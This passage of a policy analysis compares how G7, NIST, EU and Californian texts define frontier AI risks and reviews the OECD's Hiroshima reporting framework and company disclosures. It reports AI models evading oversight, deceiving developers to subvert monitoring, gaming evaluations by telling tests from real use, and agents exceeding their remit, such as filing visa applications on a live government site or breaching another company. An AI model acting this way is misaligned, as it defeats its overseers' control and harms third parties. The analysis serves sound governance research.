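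Bias is on the G7's list of risks to test for, so the code gives developers at least a starting point for finding discrimination against women. Self-replication is the only listed risk that gives them a similar starting point for a model that evades monitoring. But discrimination by AI systems has already harmed people, while most of the evidence on loss of control in 2023 came from theory and staged tests. Someone who could fix only one omission in 2023 could reasonably have chosen gender.

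NIST's profile covers gender better than the G7 code does. It notes that image generators show too few women when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges, and that fake sexual images disproportionately harm women and sexual minorities. NIST included both problems because researchers had documented them, and it left out loss of control under the same evidence rule. Its reliance on evidence therefore suited rights advocates much better than it suited safety researchers.

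### How later texts named the risks

Governments agreed on stronger wording at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ministers from countries including the whole G7 recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and gave "manipulation and deception" as one way this could happen. The OECD had revised its Principles less than three weeks earlier, but NIST's final profile came two months after the summit, and the United States had endorsed the Seoul statement.

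Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in the summer of 2024, lists risks that international approaches had identified. The recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, starts with the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment with human intent. It continues with items taken almost word for word from the G7 code, including weapons and the chain reaction that could affect a whole city. EU lawmakers thus added loss of control to the G7's list by combining two texts that the G7 governments had approved in the same week.

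The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 names four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication and evasion of human oversight. This definition is much easier to use than MIRI's, because a tester can check whether operators can still direct, modify and shut down a model.

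Companies that sign the EU code also promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge the assessed risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks and, where necessary, hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act.

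California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is binding from the start. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could cause such an incident is by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state, including loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Such deception must be reported even if nobody is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

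The large developers covered by the Californian act must also publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state does not set the thresholds or require a company to pause when a model crosses one. The EU code goes further on this point, although it is voluntary.

By 2025, lawmakers had more evidence and more company practices to draw on than the drafters of 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They also report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Definitions as detailed as those in the EU code would have been hard to write two years earlier.

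That is a better excuse for the lack of detail than for not mentioning these risks. The G7 could have named loss of control in October 2023, when its governments were about to endorse the Bletchley wording, and the OECD could have done so even more easily in May 2024, when its own report covered the subject. NIST had less excuse for omitting deception and misaligned goals, because it removed both from its draft.

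A numerical risk threshold would have been premature in 2023, but the G7 could still have asked developers to set and publish their own thresholds. Sixteen companies promised to do so at Seoul seven months later, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Extinction differs in that the later texts did not adopt it as a category either. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far below what safety researchers mean by extinction. The lower threshold is practical for legislators because a company can accept a duty to prevent 50 deaths without taking a position on whether AI could kill everyone.

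## Did the G7 code change what developers do and disclose?

The G7 code has led companies to publish a few dozen reports on how they manage AI risks. There is much less evidence that it changed how any developer tests a model or decides whether to release one. The reports answer a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. It is the only tool attached to any of the three texts for monitoring companies. (The OECD also reviews its Principles every five years, but that review is about governments.)

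### How the reporting framework works

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code. The OECD drafted questions and tested them with 20 organisations in 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary from Italy's G7 presidency. The participants ranged from developers of advanced models to firms that sell AI audits.

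The finished reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered how an organisation finds risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, and what it publishes. They also covered who is in charge and how staff handle incidents, how users can recognise AI-generated content, what safety research the organisation supports, and what it does for society. Some questions were yes-or-no with room for an explanation, and others were open-ended.

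Suppose the developer from the pathogen example, whose model helped 11 of 20 novices through practice versions of the lab steps, fills in this form. It can describe its red-teaming, its filters and its review committee truthfully and at length without mentioning the 11 novices. The OECD designed the form to compare organisations' approaches, not to judge how well they work, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, point out. Their review, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, is the most thorough outside study of the scheme. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

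Organisations could file only if they were based in an OECD country, in a country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation, or in a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group allied with the OECD. By Bogen and colleagues' count, this rule excluded organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. It also excluded Chinese developers, because China belongs to none of the three groups.

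Eligibility to file was otherwise broad. The G7 wrote its code for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", but the OECD's definition of an advanced system for this purpose is close to its definition of any AI system. Companies that only use AI could also file.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff "will not assess or verify the substance" of an organisation's report. They check only that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The organisation attests that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge and files again at least once a year. The OECD lists the organisation on its website and says that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can remove an organisation that acts inconsistently with its own report,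 but it does not look for such cases and would probably have to learn of one from a journalist or a whistleblower.

### Who filed in the first round

Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor the application of the G7 Hiroshima AI*, and all thirteen did. The OECD published 19 reports in May 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

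Bogen and colleagues list the first 24 filers. Nine were Japanese and seven American, and the rest came from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. None of the 24 came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, three of the seven countries that issued the code.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon filed reports, but Meta, xAI, Mistral and Cohere did not. The absence of Meta and Mistral left a particular gap because both had published the weights of leading models. A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public, which makes questions about securing the model and responding to misuse hardest for these developers, and outsiders would most like to read their answers.

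The list includes a South Korean preparatory school whose report is four pages longer than Anthropic's, but length is a poor guide to content. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company that marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

### What the reports contained

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and summarised the findings in a blog post, *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

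Many filers said they used red-teaming, and larger technology firms had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole. The reports contain little information for judging the quality of this work. Bogen and colleagues found that filers described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or piloting.

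The OECD found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Of the practices in the reports, this is probably the most important for frontier risks, but the G7 code does not call for it.

The findings on incidents are vaguer. The OECD reported that companies had response plans and were more willing to share lessons from failures, but a company can have a good internal plan without committing to tell anyone outside about an incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) looked at individual companies two months after the OECD's report. OpenAI described formal plans for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalation and staff on call. The institute found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents, although Google had filed a 28-page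 Hiroshima report.

The code's wording and the companies' practice are easiest to compare on provenance. The code calls for watermarks, cryptographic signatures or similar tools "where technically feasible". Larger firms were already piloting such tools, but few filers apart from some large firms had them, and the OECD (2025) called their use "limited". Most filers disclosed when users were dealing with AI, through their policies or the design of the product.

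Companies also differed in how they answered. Bogen and colleagues describe three broad patterns:

- Some developers of foundation models wrote long accounts of their governance that relied on their own published policies and remained vague about how these work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that pointed to external links.
- Business technology companies wrote detailed technical reports about safety teams, automated testing and the evaluation of frontier models.
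- Telecoms operators and IT services firms described ethics committees, security and legal review, and had little to say about frontier risks.

The companies with the most to report on frontier risks often did not give the most detail. This may be because a company that has already published a long safety framework has little reason to repeat it and can link to it instead. But the linked page can change after the OECD has published the report, which makes it hard for a reader to tell what the company was promising in 2025.

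The review has ties to the industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the review came out. Another co-author, Elham Tabassi, is the author of record of NIST's framework. These ties make the review's criticisms of the reports more convincing, but they are also a reason for more caution about its claim that the scheme "provides significant value".

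### Why companies took part

Researchers from the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 filers. Their findings appear in an OECD blog post, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which has the same title as the Brookings review. Some companies filed to show governments that they were ready for regulation, some to reassure business customers, and others with the public or job applicants in mind. Many said that preparing the report was as useful as publishing it, because lawyers, engineers and managers had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what.

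The interviews are the most direct evidence of a change inside companies, but that evidence is modest. The interviewees had all chosen to file reports, so they were likely to view the exercise favorably, and sorting out responsibilities is a smaller change than running a new test.

Business groups liked the framework mainly as a way to avoid writing separate reports for different governments. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) called it a "promising potential tool" and stressed that participation should be voluntary. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said it could streamline reporting. Salesforce went further in an OECD post titled *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

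Reports can give a company a competitive advantage only if customers can tell good ones from bad ones, and the filers resisted such comparisons. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system in June 2025, several participants strongly objected, arguing that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward them for looking good. The objection has some merit, because a company that admits a weakness would score lower than one that keeps quiet. But without any comparison, careful and careless developers are listed in the same way.

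### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a simpler version of the framework on 28 May 2026 to attract more organisations, particularly small and medium-sized businesses. The new form separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it (OECD, 2026). It also covers AI agents, and several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description.

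More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Neither Anthropic nor Meta is on the published list. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. That is six more than in the whole first round, but far fewer than the number of pledges. The OECD has moved the cut-off for its next full analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

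The OECD published the first detailed results in *Governing agentic AI* on 1 December. Of the 31 filers, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying agents' risks, and eight assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other software it connects to. One of the eight approaches the OECD describes comes from a business with fewer than ten employees.

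The tick boxes let the OECD report counts. In 2025 it could mostly say that "many" organisations did something, but now it can say that six of the 26 organisations with agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks. The shorter form still covers all seven themes.

Frontier risks could become harder to see among the other answers. The pledges came from a Paris transport operator, start-ups and several consultancies, as well as from companies that train leading models. If five of 31 filers train such models, a finding that "most organisations" do not test for help with weapons would be true but nearly useless for assessing frontier risks. The new form distinguishes between roles, so the OECD can avoid this problem if it publishes model developers' results separately.

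A ticked box also doesn't show how much effort a company has made, and the description underneath only helps if the company writes a good one. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate light version for organisations that could not answer the full questionnaire, "rather than lowering expectations for the main framework". The OECD simplified the main form instead, though it did adopt their suggestions of structured answers and questions for different roles. The process still lacks verification, and an independent audit of even a few answers would be more useful to a reader worried about frontier risks than reports from another 20 organisations.

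### What companies did about the White House commitments

Most of the G7 code's frontier content came from the White House commitments, so a study of those commitments comes closest to an outside test of the code. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

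The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Every company reported on what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the risks on the White House list, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies scored at most 67 percent each, so the average cannot exceed 21 percent. The best result, 92 percent for watermarks and provenance, is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically. The eight companies that make them averaged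 84 percent.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish what they did only under the commitment on public reporting, and a firm with excellent security has reasons not to describe it. Scale AI and Palantir, which mostly do not build frontier models, had few model weights to protect.

The scores also show how transparent companies were before they could file a report under the Hiroshima framework, though the researchers did not have this use in mind. Their evidence stops five weeks before the framework opened.

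| Company | Score, to December 2024 | Hiroshima report by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | No |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Salesforce | 50% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

The six companies that went on to file had an average score of about 72 percent. The ten that did not, including five not in the table, averaged a little over 40 percent. Filers would therefore disclose more than non-filers today even if the framework had never existed.

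### What the largest companies say about AI risks

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, has a broader scope. It covers 200 listed companies, made up of the 100 largest in the world by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People then checked every classification.

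Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62 percent of the largest 1,000. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluing of human creativity.

Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. The G7 code likewise lists bias and does not mention misaligned goals, but this is weak evidence that the code influenced what companies disclosed. Discrimination has been illegal in many countries for decades, so a company worried about lawsuits would mention it without having read the code. Also, almost no company acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which in this study include an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself, even though the G7 listed self-replication in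 2023.

The study provides little evidence about the companies that matter most to the code. Its sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed at the time. Acknowledging a risk in an annual report is also much easier than acting on it. Still, the results make it unlikely that the code's list of risks has spread far beyond the companies that build frontier models.

### Other reasons for the same behaviour

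A developer that red-teams a model to see whether it would help with weapons may be following the G7 code, but it may equally be acting on its July 2023 promise to the White House, the pledge that 16 companies made at Seoul in May 2024, or its own safety framework. Since 2025, it may also have been responding to the EU's code of practice or California's law. These texts overlap heavily, and nearly all of them are aimed at the same few companies.

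The G7 code cannot have been the original cause of companies' thresholds, because Anthropic published its policy on pausing training a month before the code appeared. The Seoul pledge also covered thresholds explicitly. The White House commitments had included weight security and red-teaming before the code did. The code may have encouraged companies to continue these practices.

Incident reports have even more possible causes. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's new AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Anthropic's report fits the code's fourth action well, but it came after new reporting laws and in a year of embarrassing failures.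 GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, companies that rogue agents had broken into, and government evaluators. When OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

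The code is more clearly responsible for the Hiroshima reports themselves, since no company would have filled in that questionnaire without it, and for the internal tidying-up that some filers described. It may also have had an indirect effect through laws and government guidelines. The EU's AI Act repeats several of the code's risks almost word for word, and Japan built the Hiroshima principles into its guidelines for business. If a developer tests for one of those risks because of the AI Act, the G7 deserves part of the credit, so the law is not purely a rival explanation.

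### Evidence that would settle it

The simplest evidence would be dated records from inside companies, such as minutes from early 2024 showing that a safety committee added a test because of the code. Such records would be stronger evidence than later reports. Bogen and colleagues recommend that filers say how their governance has changed over time and whether the Hiroshima framework or something else was the reason. Their survey asked filers whether completing the report had encouraged changes to internal policy, but the published review gives no tally of the answers.

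Researchers could also look for practices in the G7 code that were not in the White House commitments, such as publishing evaluations of risks to human rights, or marking AI-generated text as well as images and sound. If several companies started doing these things in the months after October 2023, that would be evidence that the code influenced them. An increase in red-teaming over the same period couldn't be attributed to the code, because so many other texts called for it.

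A third approach is to repeat Wang and colleagues' scoring with documents from 2026 and compare how much each company improved rather than how well it scores. Saeri and colleagues cite a climate policy study, which found that UK listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe when the UK made them report those emissions. That study could measure emissions directly and compare the companies with firms the rule did not apply to. Frontier AI has no equivalent measure, and it has no comparison group because there are only a handful of developers and all of them face most of the same pressures.

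Japanese companies may offer the best available test of the code's effect. Nine of the first 24 filers were Japanese, and some of them probably do little business in California or the EU and made no promises to the White House. If those companies began testing or disclosing more after they joined, American pledges and European law would be weak explanations. Researchers would still have to separate the code's effect from that of Japan's own guidelines, which share some of its text.
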